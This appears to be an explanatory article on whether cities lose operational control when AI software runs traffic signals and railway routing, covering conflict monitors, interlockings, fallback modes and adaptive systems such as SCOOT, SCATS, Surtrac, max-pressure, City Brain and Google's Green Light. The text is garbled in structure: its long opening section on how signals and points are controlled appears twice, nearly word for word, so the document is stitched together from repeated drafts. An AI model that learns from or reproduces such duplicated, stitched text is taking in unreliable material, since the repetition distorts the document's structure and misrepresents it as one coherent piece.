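# Loss of Human Control over AI-Run Urban Traffic and Rail Networks

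## How traffic signals and railway points are controlled

Urban traffic control means deciding who moves and who waits on a city's streets and railway lines. Streets rely mainly on traffic signals. Railways use both signals and points, the movable rails (switches, in American usage) that direct a train onto one track or another. For decades, engineers calculated traffic signal timings in advance and stored them as a schedule. When the train timetable broke down, railway staff called dispatchers decided the order, route and priority of trains by hand. Software now does part of both jobs. It uses camera and vehicle data to time traffic signals, routes fleets of cars, and recommends or sets train routes.

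One fear about this change is that the people responsible for a network will lose the ability to control it. The fear has some basis, since driverless taxis stopped in large numbers in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan in March 2026. How justified it is depends a good deal on the equipment that controls signals and points, starting with the metal cabinet at the kerb.

### From detector to lamp

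When a car on a side street pulls up at the stop line of a junction with a main street, a detector registers it, using a wire loop under the asphalt, a camera or radar. The detector sends a request for service, which engineers term a "call", to the controller, a small rugged computer in the roadside cabinet. The controller uses stored timing rules to determine which movements get green next, and for how long. It runs on low voltage and cannot power the lamps directly, so it operates load switches that send them mains current (120 volts in the United States). Most cabinets have at least 12 of these switches and many modern ones have 16, according to the *Traffic Signal Program Handbook*, a guide for the US Federal Highway Administration (Balke, Sunkari and colleagues, 2023).

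Four terms describe the timing of a traffic signal. A phase is a set of non-conflicting traffic movements that get a green light together. A cycle is one complete run through the phases. A split is the part of the cycle given to one phase, including its yellow and the short all-red pause that follows. The offset sets when a junction's main green starts relative to a shared clock, and therefore relative to neighbouring junctions.

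In an invented example, the cycle lasts 90 seconds. The main street's split is 50 seconds (45 of green, 4 of yellow and 1 of all-red), its left turns get 15 and the side street gets 25. The next junction along the main street is 400 metres away, which takes 36 seconds at 40 km/h. If its main green starts 36 seconds after the first junction's, a group of cars that leaves the first junction together reaches the second on green.

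Signals differ in how freely they can change these numbers. An archived 2008 manual from the Federal Highway Administration distinguishes pre-timed control, in which every interval has a fixed length, from actuated control, in which detectors call for a green and extend it. Adaptive signal control recalculates the timing from live traffic measurements. The glossary of the National Academies' *Signal Timing Manual* (2015) defines it mainly as control that "does not operate with time-of-day plans". Some intervals are still protected. A coordinated signal has a point in the cycle, the force-off, at which a phase must end even if cars are still coming, but according to the National Academies a force-off cannot override the clearance times that let traffic leave the junction.

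### The device that can overrule the controller

All of that depends on the controller working properly. The conflict monitor, a separate device in the same cabinet, is there for when it doesn't. The monitor (newer versions are called malfunction management units) stores a table of the green signals that may appear together at that junction. It measures voltage on the circuits that feed the lamps, so it responds to the power that actually reaches them, whatever command the controller sent.

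If a load switch sticks or a software fault turns both streets green, the monitor detects voltage on two greens that its table does not allow together. If the voltage lasts longer than a fraction of a second, the monitor trips a set of relays, which disconnect the lamps from normal operation and connect them to a flasher unit, so every green goes dark. According to Balke and colleagues, all movements then usually get flashing red. In the United States, this means drivers must stop and go on only when the way is clear. The monitor also trips if a group of lamps has no proper voltage at all, or if the controller's own operating voltage goes wrong.

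Caltrans' *Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals* (2026), a chapter of California's traffic control manual, requires every signal to have an independent flasher that both the conflict monitor and a manual switch can start. The lamps must keep flashing even if someone removes the controller, the monitor, or both from the cabinet. When a program starts the flashing on a schedule, a green light must turn yellow before it turns red. When the monitor or the manual switch starts it, the change may come at any moment. This can be abrupt for some drivers, but it ends a conflict at once.

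A tripped junction stays in flashing mode until a technician can fix the problem, according to *Is it possible for two conflicting directions of traffic*, a 2021 answer to residents by Jefferson County in the United States.

### One train's route

The railway equivalent of the conflict monitor is the interlocking, which must give permission before anything can move. A conflict monitor instead lets the controller act and intervenes if the result is dangerous.

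Suppose a branch line joins a main line just outside a station, and a train on the main line is approaching platform 2. A signaller or a piece of software requests a route for it. The interlocking first checks that no conflicting route is set and that every section of track along the route is clear. (A common way to detect a train is to run a weak current through the rails, which the train's wheels short-circuit.) The interlocking then moves the points into position and waits for contacts on them to confirm that the rails have moved fully and locked. Only then can the signal change from red. The points cannot move while the route is set. Once the train has passed the signal, the signal returns to red, and the interlocking frees the track behind the train for other routes.

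Now someone requests a route for train B from the branch into the same platform. The check fails because A's route already holds the points and the track, so the points don't move and B's signal stays red. The result is the same whether the request came from a tired signaller or a very capable scheduling program. Faults also tend to keep the signal red. For example, a broken wire in the track circuit has the same effect as a train standing there.

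Red is the safe state for a railway signal, but it disrupts traffic more than flashing lights do at a road junction, where drivers can still take turns. A train at a signal stuck on red has to wait until staff authorise it to pass, usually at low speed and under special rules. The interlocking cannot brake a train that runs past a red signal; separate train-protection equipment does that.

The Swiss Federal Railways' network has more than 12,000 switches and 32,000 signals, according to *AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility network infrastructures* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024). The paper also reports that operators still reschedule trains around disruptions mainly by hand, with help from various software tools.

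### What bad timing can and cannot do

The conflict monitor and the interlocking belong to the safety layer, the fixed equipment that blocks dangerous combinations whatever commands the software above it sends. That software is the optimisation layer, which selects among the states the safety layer permits. It determines which approach gets green and for how long on a street, and which train goes first, by which track and to which platform on a railway. For US procurement, the Federal Highway Administration's *Model Systems Engineering Documents for Central Traffic Signal Systems* (2019) make a similar distinction within the signal system, treating the processor that runs adaptive timing as separate from regular signal functions even when it sits in the same roadside cabinet.

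A bad optimiser can still cause congestion within those limits. In the earlier example, the main street gets 45 seconds of green in every 90. A lane's capacity is roughly the flow it would carry under constant green, multiplied by the fraction of the cycle that is green. If the flow under constant green is a round 1,800 cars an hour, the capacity is 900, which is enough for 850 arrivals an hour. If the software moves five seconds of green to the side street, capacity falls to 800. Each hour, 50 cars then don't get through, and at seven metres per car the queue grows by 350 metres an hour. In about 70 minutes it reaches the previous junction, 400 metres back, and starts to block traffic heading in other directions, which engineers call spillback. The conflict monitor doesn't detect a fault because every lamp has worked correctly.

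An ambulance in that queue is stuck too. Many signals can give an emergency vehicle a green on request, but this is of little use if the cars ahead have nowhere to go. A similar problem occurs on the railway when a slow freight train is sent through a junction just ahead of an express. The route is safe and correctly locked, but the trains behind run late for half an hour.

Bad optimisation normally causes delay, blocked emergency routes and, if it goes on long enough, gridlock, but not simultaneous green lights for conflicting traffic. I think people who imagine rogue software turning every light green tend to underrate this protection, though it has gaps.

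## How traffic signals and railway points are controlled

Urban traffic control determines who moves and who waits on a city's streets and railway lines. Streets are controlled mainly by traffic signals, and railways by signals and points, the movable rails (switches, in American usage) that send a train onto one track or another. For decades, engineers calculated traffic signal timings in advance and stored them as a schedule. When the train timetable broke down, dispatchers decided the order, route and priority of trains by hand. Software now does part of both jobs. It times signals using camera and vehicle data, routes fleets of cars, and recommends or sets the paths of trains.

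One fear about this change is that the people responsible for a network will lose the power to run it. The fear has some basis, since driverless taxis stopped in large numbers in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan in March 2026. How far it is justified depends a good deal on the control equipment, starting with the metal cabinet at the kerb.

### From detector to lamp

When a car on a side street reaches the stop line at a main street, a detector registers it, using a wire loop under the asphalt, a camera or radar. The detector sends a request for service, known to engineers as a "call", to the controller, a small rugged computer in a roadside cabinet. The controller applies its timing rules to determine which movements get green next and for how long. It runs on low voltage and cannot power the lamps itself, so it operates load switches that send them mains current (120 volts in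 the United States). Balke, Sunkari and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic Signal Program Handbook*, a guide for the US Federal Highway Administration, report that most cabinets have at least 12 of these switches and many modern ones have 16.

Four terms describe a controller's signal timing. A phase is a set of non-conflicting movements that get green together. A cycle is one complete run through the phases. A split is the part of the cycle given to one phase, including its yellow and the short all-red period that follows. The offset sets when a junction's main green starts relative to a shared clock, and therefore relative to the main greens at neighbouring junctions.

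In a hypothetical example, the cycle lasts 90 seconds. The main street's split is 50 seconds (45 of green, 4 of yellow and 1 of all-red), its left turns get 15 and the side street gets 25. The next junction along the main street is 400 metres away, and cars at 40 km/h take 36 seconds to reach it. If its main green starts 36 seconds after the first junction's, cars that leave the first junction together arrive at the second on green.

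Traffic signals differ in how freely they can change their timing. An archived 2008 manual from the Federal Highway Administration distinguishes pre-timed control, in which every interval has a fixed length, from actuated control, in which detectors trigger a green and extend it. Adaptive signal control recalculates the timing from live traffic measurements and, according to the glossary of the National Academies' *Signal Timing Manual* (2015), "does not operate with time-of-day plans". Signals still cannot alter some intervals. In a coordinated signal, a phase must end at a point in the cycle called the force-off, even if cars are still coming. According to the National Academies, a force-off cannot override the clearance times that let traffic leave the junction.

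### The device that can overrule the controller

The conflict monitor, a separate device in the same cabinet, guards against controller faults. Newer versions are called malfunction management units. The monitor stores a table of the greens that may appear together at that junction. It measures the voltage on the circuits that feed the lamps, so it responds to what actually reaches them, whatever command the controller sent.

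If a load switch sticks, or a software fault turns both streets green, the monitor detects voltage on two greens that its table does not allow together. If the voltage lasts longer than a fraction of a second, the monitor trips a set of relays, which disconnect the lamps from normal operation and connect them to a flasher unit. Every green goes dark, and usually, according to Balke and colleagues, all movements then get flashing red, which tells American drivers to stop and go on only when the way is clear. The same thing happens if a group of lamps has no proper voltage or if the controller's own operating voltage goes wrong.

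Caltrans' *Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals* (2026), a chapter of California's traffic control manual, keeps this path independent by requiring a separate flasher at every signal. The conflict monitor and a manual switch must each be able to start it, and the lamps must keep flashing even if someone removes the controller, the monitor, or both from the cabinet. When a program starts the flashing on a schedule, a green light must turn yellow before it turns red. When the monitor or the manual switch starts it, the change may come at any moment, which is abrupt for some drivers but ends a conflict at once.

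When a junction trips, its signals keep flashing until a technician can fix the problem, according to *Is it possible for two conflicting directions of traffic*, a 2021 answer to residents from Jefferson County in the United States.

### One train's route

The railway's counterpart to the conflict monitor is the interlocking, which keeps a signal red unless it has first permitted the change. A conflict monitor intervenes only after the controller has acted, if the result is dangerous.

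Suppose a train is approaching a station on a main line, and a branch line joins the main line just outside the station. A signaller or a piece of software requests a route to the platform. The interlocking checks that no conflicting route is already set and that every section of track along the route is clear. A common way to detect a train is to run a weak current through the rails, which the train's wheels short-circuit. The interlocking then moves the points to the right position and waits for contacts on them to confirm that the rails have moved all the way and locked. Only then can the signal change from red. The points cannot move while the route is set. Once the train has passed the signal, the signal returns to red, and the interlocking frees the track behind the train for other routes.

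If someone then requests a route for train B from the branch into the same platform, the check fails because train A's route already holds the points and the track. The points stay where they are and B's signal stays red, whether the request came from a tired signaller or a sophisticated scheduling program. Faults also tend to keep signals red. For example, a broken wire in the track circuit has the same effect as a train standing there.

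Red is the safe state for a railway signal, but it is disruptive. Drivers can take turns at a road junction when the signals are flashing, but a train at a signal stuck on red must wait until staff authorise it to pass, usually at low speed and under special rules. The interlocking cannot brake a train that runs past a red signal; separate train-protection equipment does that.

Mussi, Losapio and colleagues (2024) report in *AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility network infrastructures* that the Swiss Federal Railways' network has more than 12,000 switches and 32,000 signals. They also report that operators still manage the trains on such a network mainly manually, with help from software tools.

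### What bad timing can and cannot do

The conflict monitor and the interlocking belong to the safety layer, the fixed equipment that blocks dangerous combinations whatever the software above it requests. That software is the optimisation layer, which chooses among the states the safety layer permits. It sets which approach gets a green light and for how long on a street, and which train goes first, by which track and to which platform on a railway. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Model Systems Engineering Documents for Central Traffic Signal Systems* (2019) also distinguishes the processor that runs adaptive timing from regular signal functions, even when that processor is in a roadside cabinet.

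A bad optimiser can block a junction while staying inside those limits. The main street in the earlier example has 45 seconds of green in every 90. A lane's capacity is roughly the flow it would carry under constant green, multiplied by green time over cycle time. With a round figure of 1,800 cars an hour under constant green, that gives 900, which is enough if 850 cars an hour arrive. If the software moves five seconds of green to the side street, capacity falls to 800. Then 50 cars an hour don't get through, and at seven metres per car the queue grows by 350 metres an hour. In about 70 minutes it reaches the previous junction, 400 metres back, and starts to block traffic bound for other streets, which engineers call spillback. The conflict monitor doesn't detect a fault because every lamp has worked correctly.

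An ambulance in that queue is stuck too. Many signals can turn green for an emergency vehicle on request, but this helps little if the cars ahead have nowhere to go. On the railway, a similar mistake lets a slow freight train through a junction just ahead of an express, which delays the express even though the route is safe and correctly locked.

Bad optimisation normally causes delay, blocked emergency routes and, if it goes on long enough, gridlock, but not simultaneous green lights for conflicting traffic. This is a real protection, and the popular picture of rogue software turning every light in a city green leaves it out.

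Conflict monitors have gaps. A monitor measures voltage, so it cannot detect when a signal head faces the wrong traffic, which Jefferson County warns occasionally happens after accidents and strong winds. The table of permitted greens can also be set up wrongly. Engineers deliberately allow some conflicts, such as letting drivers at many junctions turn left through gaps in oncoming traffic, and leave these to the driver's judgement. Signals at roadworks may have no monitor, because the Federal Highway Administration's 2009 national manual, since replaced, recommended conflict monitors on temporary and portable signals but did not require them. None of these gaps comes from optimisation software, and signals run by a clockwork timer would have them too.

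### How a junction falls back

A junction has several simpler fallback modes between running well and not running at all. The details depend on the equipment and the agency's settings, but the order typically starts with adaptive timing.

If the adaptive software fails or loses the data it needs, the controller can return to a stored timetable. The Federal Highway Administration says most pre-timed controls carry several plans, with different cycles, splits and offsets for different periods of the day. According to MARC's *OGL traffic signal basics* (2023), an operator at a traffic management centre in some areas can also pick a plan by hand, for an accident or roadworks. A stored plan suits the traffic its designer expected, which may differ from today's traffic. It also depends on the junctions' clocks agreeing. If one junction's clock drifts by ten seconds, the 36-second offset in the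 example above becomes 26 or 46 seconds, and the cars no longer arrive at the intended time.

The next level below the timetable is isolated operation, in which each junction responds to its own detectors and takes no account of its neighbours. Below that is flashing operation. TxDOT's *Flashing Operation*, guidance from the Texas transport department, calls for flashing red on every approach when the cause is a malfunction. At the lowest level, the power is out and the signals are dark. Balke and colleagues point out that modern LED lamps draw so little current that agencies can keep them lit on batteries for a while. Once the batteries run down, drivers have to work out among themselves who goes first, and many US states tell them to treat the junction as an all-way stop.

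A junction can skip some of these steps. A conflict sends it from the highest mode straight to flashing, and a power cut sends it straight to dark if it has no batteries. Agencies also choose a lower mode on purpose, for example by scheduling flashing operation for part of the day. When a junction returns to normal operation from all-red flashing, Caltrans recommends at least six seconds of steady red before the main street gets a green.

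The upper steps are easy to miss because the lamps still run through green, yellow and red. A driver would hardly notice that the adaptive software had stopped, and an operator might not either without an alarm. Balke and colleagues therefore include failure notifications among the functions of an adaptive system, and the sample validation plan attached to the Federal Highway Administration's model documents has a test case for failure and fallback.

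### Four abilities

Operational control means that an operator can see the state of the network, predict what it will do next, intervene in time and restore normal service. Cities occasionally lose each of these abilities even when no AI is involved.

If a communications line fails, the signals at a junction keep working, but operators in the control centre can no longer monitor them. Technicians then have to drive out to check the equipment or change its timings.

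Engineers can fail to predict the effects of even routine changes. For example, a resident complains about the wait on a side street, and an engineer gives it a few more seconds of green. The Federal Highway Administration cautions, in its archived manual's advice on field adjustments, that such local fixes do not usually take account of nearby junctions. The change may cause a new queue two streets away, where nobody is checking for one.

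Operators can intervene in signal control, but it is harder to do so in time. For example, if a football match runs into extra time, the crowd may come out after the special signal plan has ended. The operator sees this on camera and knows that the streets around the stadium will fill, but they are already full by the time someone with the authority to change the plan answers the phone.

Suppose a storm leaves 40 junctions in flashing mode and the city has four technicians on duty. If each junction takes a technician half an hour, including driving, restoring all 40 takes five hours, even if the power returns quickly.

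These everyday failures are the baseline for judging any claim that software has taken control away, since a city that could never predict where its queues would go cannot have lost that ability to a computer.

### Who acts, and what counts as AI

How much an operator needs the four abilities depends on what the software may do without a person's approval. Some software only recommends actions. Mussi and colleagues describe a planned assistant that analyses the trains and tracks in a dispatcher's area and proposes options when traffic departs from the schedule, leaving the choice to the dispatcher. Intertraffic's *Why traffic management will always need humans*, an undated opinion piece from the trade press, predicts a similar arrangement for roads, in which software suggests diversions and signal plans while people deal with burst water mains and power failures. It includes no measurements,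 so it's better evidence of what the trade expects than of what control rooms do.

Other software acts unless someone stops it. In a second railway case from the same European research project that plans the assistant, an automated system reschedules trains in real time while a person constantly monitors it. The person can adjust the system's configuration and judge when it needs retraining, but it is less clear whether that amounts to a veto. A road system that retimed 300 junctions every five minutes would make an average of one change per second, too fast for anyone to review. The software would in practice act alone, even if the operator had the formal power to stop any change.

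A control system that acts without human approval is not alarming in itself. An ordinary actuated signal extends a green thousands of times a day with no one watching, and the conflict monitor is designed to trip without anyone's approval. Both have very few possible actions, whereas an optimiser that can redirect traffic across half a city has many, and its mistakes can take an hour to show.

People apply the label "AI" to control software that ranges from fixed optimisation rules to learned policies. With fixed rules, engineers specify what to minimise, such as total delay, and the software compares possible timings and picks the best. Learned policies come from reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts itself towards those that earn more reward. Either kind can recommend actions, act unless stopped or act alone, so the label doesn't show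 which of these a system does. Engineers who dislike the result of a written rule can find the rule and change it, but a learned policy has no such rule to edit, so they have to retrain it or restrict what it may do.

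## How adaptive signals turn camera and vehicle data into green time

Adaptive signal control runs in a loop all day. Sensors detect traffic, software estimates the length of each queue, a rule converts the estimates into signal timings, and the controller applies them. British engineers had such a loop working on real streets by 1981, and much of what cities now announce as AI traffic control follows the same steps with richer data.

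### From a wire in the road to a queue

A wire loop registers only whether a vehicle is above it. If the loop is at the stop line, the first car to stop at a red light covers it, and the loop's reading is the same whether one car is waiting or twenty. Britain's Transport and Road Research Laboratory began developing an adaptive system called SCOOT in 1973. Its designers therefore put the loop at the far end of the street, just past the previous junction.

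Hunt, Robertson and colleagues explain in *SCOOT* (1981) that the computer stores the usual driving time from the loop to the stop line. On the 400-metre street in the earlier example, this is about 36 seconds. If the light will be red when a car arrives, the computer adds the car to the queue. During green, it subtracts cars at a preset rate until the queue is empty. With the same example's figures and steady arrivals, about 11 cars queue while the light isn't green, and the queue takes about 40 of the 45 seconds of green to clear.

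The estimate can be wrong because some cars cross the loop and then park or turn into a side road, and some queues move off more slowly than the preset rate. SCOOT checks for such errors. For example, if stationary cars cover the loop before the predicted queue is long enough to reach it, the prediction is probably too low. Engineers also have to compare predicted queues with real ones when they install the system.

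Cameras and radar can cover a whole stretch of road, so the software has less to infer. Position data from phones and vehicles cover streets without detectors, but only for a sample of the traffic. If one car in ten reports its position, there is a 28% chance that a queue of 12 cars contains no reporting car. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which a controller that relies on connected vehicles, which transmit their position, performed worse when those vehicles were very scarce or unevenly spread.

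### SCOOT and SCATS

SCOOT (Split, Cycle and Offset Optimisation Technique) has a separate optimiser for each of the three settings in its name. Each optimiser uses a traffic model to predict the delays and stops that would result from a small change. A British government Traffic Advisory Leaflet, *The "SCOOT" Urban Traffic Control System* (1999), gives the step sizes. The split optimiser can move each change of lights by one to four seconds. The offset optimiser can shift a junction's timing by four seconds once per cycle. The cycle optimiser normally runs every five minutes for a whole group of junctions and changes their shared cycle by 4, 8 or 16 seconds. It aims to keep the busiest junction at 90% of capacity.

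The main street in the example runs at 94% of capacity (850 cars out of 900), so if it were the busiest, SCOOT would tend to lengthen the cycle. A longer cycle loses a smaller share of its time to yellow and all-red. If each of three phases loses five seconds, the loss is 17% of a 90-second cycle and 14% of a 106-second one.

SCOOT's designers kept the steps small because earlier systems, which replaced whole signal plans every time the traffic changed, disrupted the flow so often that they did worse than simply switching plans by time of day. Small steps also help an operator predict what will happen next. Shifting an offset by 20 seconds takes at least five cycles, or seven and a half minutes with 90-second cycles, which leaves time to notice a drift in the wrong direction. A 1996 version allowed larger steps when cycles are long or an incident is under way. It could also use historical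 data in place of a faulty detector's readings, so that the junction still adapts, but partly to traffic from previous weeks.

No person approves the steps. The central computer sends each instruction to the roadside equipment, which returns a confirmation or a fault report. According to the Traffic Advisory Leaflet, SCOOT "does not need the full time attention of an operator". Cities had given software final command over green time, within the limits of the safety layer, well before anyone marketed it as AI. Engineers kept the power to set its priorities. In Kingston town centre, for example, they had SCOOT hold traffic back on the approach roads so that the one-way system in the middle would not jam.

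The evidence for SCOOT is fairly good, partly because its developers chose a demanding comparison. Hunt and colleagues surveyed 62 signals in Glasgow and Coventry and found that SCOOT cut delay by an average of about 12% against fixed plans that engineers had optimised on recent data. Most cities don't have such plans. The Traffic Advisory Leaflet estimates that a fixed plan decays by about 3% a year and that SCOOT's advantage over a typical fixed-time system is 20%. In a 1993 demonstration in Toronto, delays fell by an average of 14% against the existing plans, and by 61% after a baseball game, when no stored plan fitted the crowd. SCOOT's measured benefit can therefore vary widely depending on what it replaces.

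London had more than 3,890 signal sites under SCOOT by 2016, according to Local Transport Today's *TfL's partnering plan to enhance SCOOT* (2016). ITS International's *TfL expands SCOOT adaptive traffic management* reports that delay fell by 12.84% at 600 London junctions, a result from traffic models that the city then validated. London has since moved almost 4,000 junctions and more than 16,000 detectors to a cloud-based system in two weeks, according to UKAuthority's *Transport for London deploys new traffic signal system*. TfL, the city's transport authority, says the new platform supports FUSION, an optimiser that can replace SCOOT. FUSION adds data from buses and connected vehicles. According to ERTICO, a European partnership for transport technology, it weighs the needs of all road users, whereas SCOOT mainly minimises vehicle delay and stops. TfL committed in its 2026 strategy to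 giving FUSION more data and computing power, according to TransportXtra's *TfL launches London on the Move strategy*.

SCATS, the Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System, generally uses detectors at the stop line to measure how fully traffic used the last green. If a 40-second green carried steady traffic for only 20 seconds, the next one can be shorter. The software then selects timings from a library of plans. SCATS runs in 216 cities in 33 countries, making it much more common than any newer AI product for automatic traffic control.

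Both systems coordinate many junctions from central or regional computers. Al Asif and colleagues point out that one central failure can therefore disrupt adaptive coordination across a large part of the network, although each junction still has its own controller to fall back on.

### Surtrac plans one junction at a time

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed Surtrac, which works without a central optimiser. Software at each junction treats approaching groups of cars like jobs in a workshop and calculates the best order to let them through.

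Suppose the side street has the green and three cars are waiting. On the main street, eight cars will arrive five seconds from now. Each car needs two seconds to cross, and changing the lights takes five seconds. If the junction serves the side street first, its three cars clear in 6 seconds and the main street gets its green at second 11. The eight cars there each wait 6 seconds, a total of 48. If the junction switches at once, the main street's cars cross without delay between seconds 5 and 21, but the three cars on the side street each wait until second 26, a total of 78. The junction serves the side street first because that causes less total delay.

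It then sends the next junction on the main street a forecast that eight cars will leave between seconds 11 and 27. The drive takes 36 seconds, so that junction can schedule for their arrival between seconds 47 and 63. Every few seconds, all the junctions measure again and make new schedules. Forecasts pass from neighbour to neighbour, so a junction can prepare for cars that its own detectors have not yet registered.

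Surtrac has run on real streets since June 2012, when a pilot began at nine junctions in the East Liberty district of Pittsburgh. Each junction issues its own commands and there is no central plan, so an operator who wants to know why a light changed has to look at that junction's schedule and the messages it received.

### The max-pressure rule

Max-pressure control is also decentralised, but it needs no schedule or forecast. For each direction, it takes the number of cars waiting at the junction and subtracts the number already queuing on the street beyond. For example, if 12 cars are waiting to go north–south and 10 are queuing beyond the junction, north–south scores 12 − 10 = 2. If 8 are waiting to go east–west and 1 is queuing beyond, east–west scores 8 − 1 = 7. If both directions can discharge cars at the same rate, east–west gets the green, even though fewer cars are waiting there.

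A person at the kerb would find this odd and might well report a fault, since the signal is holding 12 drivers to let 8 go. It would also look arbitrary to an operator with a camera on that one junction, who could see only the same two queues. The signal holds the north–south cars because they would only join the back of another queue down the road and might block the next junction. If that queue shrinks from 10 cars to 4, north–south scores 8 and gets the green, even though nothing at the junction itself has changed. An operator with all four queue lengths on a screen could check the decision in seconds.

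In general form, a movement from street *l* to street *m* has the weight

w(l,m) = z(l,m) − Σ r(m,p) × z(m,p)

where z(l,m) is the queue for that movement, and the sum runs over every street *p* that cars can take from *m*. The term r(m,p) is the share of cars that take it. The downstream figure is therefore a weighted average. The 10 in the example could mean that half the cars will go straight on at the next junction, where 12 are queuing, and half will turn, where 8 are queuing. The pressure of a phase is

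P(phase) = Σ w(l,m) × c(l,m)

where the sum covers the movements in that phase and c(l,m) is the rate at which each can discharge under green. The controller picks the phase with the highest pressure. If the north–south street could discharge four times as many cars as the other, its pressure would be 2 × 4 = 8 against 7, and it would get the green after all.

According to *Two-layer adaptive signal control framework for large-scale dynamically-congested networks* (2022), the rule can work with just queue measurements from the streets around the junction and the proportion of vehicles making each turn, without a traffic forecast.

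Max-pressure came from radio networks, where it decides which link may transmit, and it has a mathematical guarantee that most signal software lacks. Pravin Varaiya proved in 2013 that if any signal timing at all can stop a network's queues from growing without limit, max-pressure can too. The proof, which Al Asif and colleagues set out, tracks the sum of the squares of all queues, |X(t)|². Under max-pressure its expected change from one step to the next is at most

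k − ε|X(t)|

where k and ε are constants and ε is positive. Once the queues are large enough, this expression is negative, so they tend to shrink again.

The guarantee applies to a simplified city where queues take up no space, cars reach the next queue instantly, every turning movement has its own lane, and the turning shares never change. Real streets can fill up, and the basic formula doesn't account for this. If the street beyond the junction has room for only 10 cars and is full, the formula still gives north–south a pressure of 2. If east–west scored 1, north–south would get the green even though its cars had no room to move forward.

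Researchers have tried to fix this by dividing each queue by the space available. Twelve cars on a street that holds 40 count as 0.3 and a full street ahead counts as 1, so the weight becomes 0.3 − 1, or −0.7, and cars no longer get a green to enter the full street. But one extra car now counts for more on a short street than on a long one, and in light traffic short streets can get needlessly long greens.

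Drivers and pedestrians also expect the lights to follow a regular order, which the basic rule doesn't provide. Cyclic versions keep the order and divide the green time in proportion to pressure, subject to a minimum for each phase. With pressures of 2 and 7 and 80 seconds to share, north–south would get about 18 seconds and east–west about 62, which would seem less strange to people waiting than skipping a street altogether.

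Most of the evidence for max-pressure comes from simulation. In one field trial that Al Asif and colleagues cite, a cyclic version based on travel times cut travel time by a modest 4% compared with optimised fixed-time control, a strong baseline. In another trial, at seven junctions in India and Indonesia, a controller using crowdsourced data generally reduced delays compared with fixed-time control. That controller ignored downstream queues, so the trial did not test the subtraction of downstream from upstream queues that defines max-pressure.

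### City Brain and the Chinese police systems

The best-known AI traffic system is City Brain, which Alibaba built for its home city of Hangzhou. According to CNN, it combines video from junction cameras with GPS data from cars and buses. Shen reports in *Alibaba's City Brain project wants to help governments manage cities in China* that the traffic police let it change some lights itself. By Alibaba's count, it controlled 128 signals, 24 downtown and 104 in Xiaoshan District. Shen wrote for a unit of the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owned, as the article discloses.

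Kazinform's *AI-driven technology reshaping city traffic in China* reports that average speed on the roads at 128 junctions rose by 15.3%. In January 2019, CNN reported that the system covered more than 1,000 signals and that Hangzhou had dropped from fifth to 57th among China's most congested cities, which Alibaba credited to City Brain. The ranking is weak evidence of that effect, since a city's position also improves when congestion gets worse elsewhere. These figures are more than seven years old and don't show how much of the city the system controls today.

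In January 2026, Shanghai's police announced that an AI model at 360 junctions had raised average vehicle speeds by 12.9%, according to the Shanghai government's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026). They planned to extend it to 1,800 junctions by the end of October. The police supplied these results and also developed the wider system. The Shanghai government's *AI-powered traffic management eases congestion in Shanghai* (2025) reports that this system monitors traffic at 33,000 junctions and can simulate a measure before anyone applies it. The 360 figure is the relevant one for operational control, because monitoring is a much weaker power than control.

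In one clear case of signal timing from the 2025 report, the system lengthened the east–west phase and shortened the north–south one at Wanhangdu Road and Yuyuan Road. Average speed rose by 14.4% and stops per vehicle fell by 10.6%, while traffic grew by 3.3%. A larger figure from 2026, a 51.2% rise in speed near Changhai Hospital, came from a tidal lane, which changes direction with demand, so it isn't evidence for better signal timing. The police's statements don't make clear whether the software applies a new timing by itself or an officer approves it first, so an observer can't tell from them whether Shanghai's system acts alone.

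Beijing has newer, smaller schemes. 新京报 (the Beijing News), in *"AI交警"上岗，提升通行效率也是治堵良策* (2026), describes a signal-control agent that now controls the lights on Chaoyang Road using radar data. By August, the agent was in use at 62 junctions in Chaoyang District. On a round trip past 58 signals outside peak hours, stops fell from 18 or 19 to 7 or 8. The newspaper is enthusiastic but calls for a plan to let people take over if sensors or networks fail. In Haidian District, the city is testing a large AI model on video from 13 junctions. 京报网 (the Beijing Daily's website), in *北京红绿灯用上AI大模型！试点区域通行体验明显改善* (2026), reports a marked improvement there but gives no measurement.

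A proper test of any of these systems would compare its junctions with similar ones that kept their old timing over the same period. The reports on Hangzhou, Shanghai and Beijing mention no such comparison. Without one, a rise in speed may partly reflect school holidays, a new metro line or the end of roadworks. Police also have good reason to start with the worst junctions, some of which would have improved anyway.

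*An Offline Meta Black-box Optimization Framework for Adaptive Design* (2024) describes retiming 26 real signals using green times calculated from five weeks of camera data. The study compared the resulting traffic with traffic in the most similar week of the same month and found improvement in most hours, but not all. This comparison is weaker than one with a control group, but it avoids comparing a busy month with a quiet one.

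Even a real gain doesn't show that AI was necessary. Elk Grove in California synchronised more than 100 signals with equipment it already had. City data show 21% less driving time and 41% fewer stops at red lights on the roads in the programme, according to CBS News' *Elk Grove synchronizes more than 100 traffic lights*. These are also a city's own figures without a reported control group, and drivers on some cross streets may wait longer. Still, 21% is a larger number than Hangzhou's or Shanghai's, and it came from coordination that engineers have practised for decades. (Travel time and speed aren't quite the same measure: a 15.3% higher speed shortens a trip by about 13%.)

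Dubai's planned system is at an earlier stage. Khaleej Times' *AI-powered traffic lights in Dubai expected to cut congestion* (2026) reports that an official expects it to cut congestion by 10%, but nobody has measured its effect yet.

### Software that proposes and engineers who decide

Google's Green Light leaves the final decision on signal timing to people. It uses driving patterns from Google Maps to estimate how a signal currently runs and where cars stop unnecessarily, then recommends a new timing. City engineers review the recommendation and, if they accept it, enter it through their own system. About 20 cities take part, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google AI to improve traffic flow*.

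In Vancouver's pilot, which began in July 2026 and runs to the end of 2027, Google has no connection to the city's signals, and the city doesn't give Google its timing plans. If Google's Green Light service stopped, every traffic light in Vancouver would keep working as before. This separation also means that Green Light cannot respond to a crash or a football crowd, because an engineer has to act on its advice first.

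Google says the programme has shown the potential to cut stop-and-go traffic by up to 30% and emissions by up to 10% at junctions. These are best-case figures, and the one for emissions is an estimate. Google also measures the results of its own recommendations, so a city would learn more from an independent study that compared changed junctions with unchanged ones.

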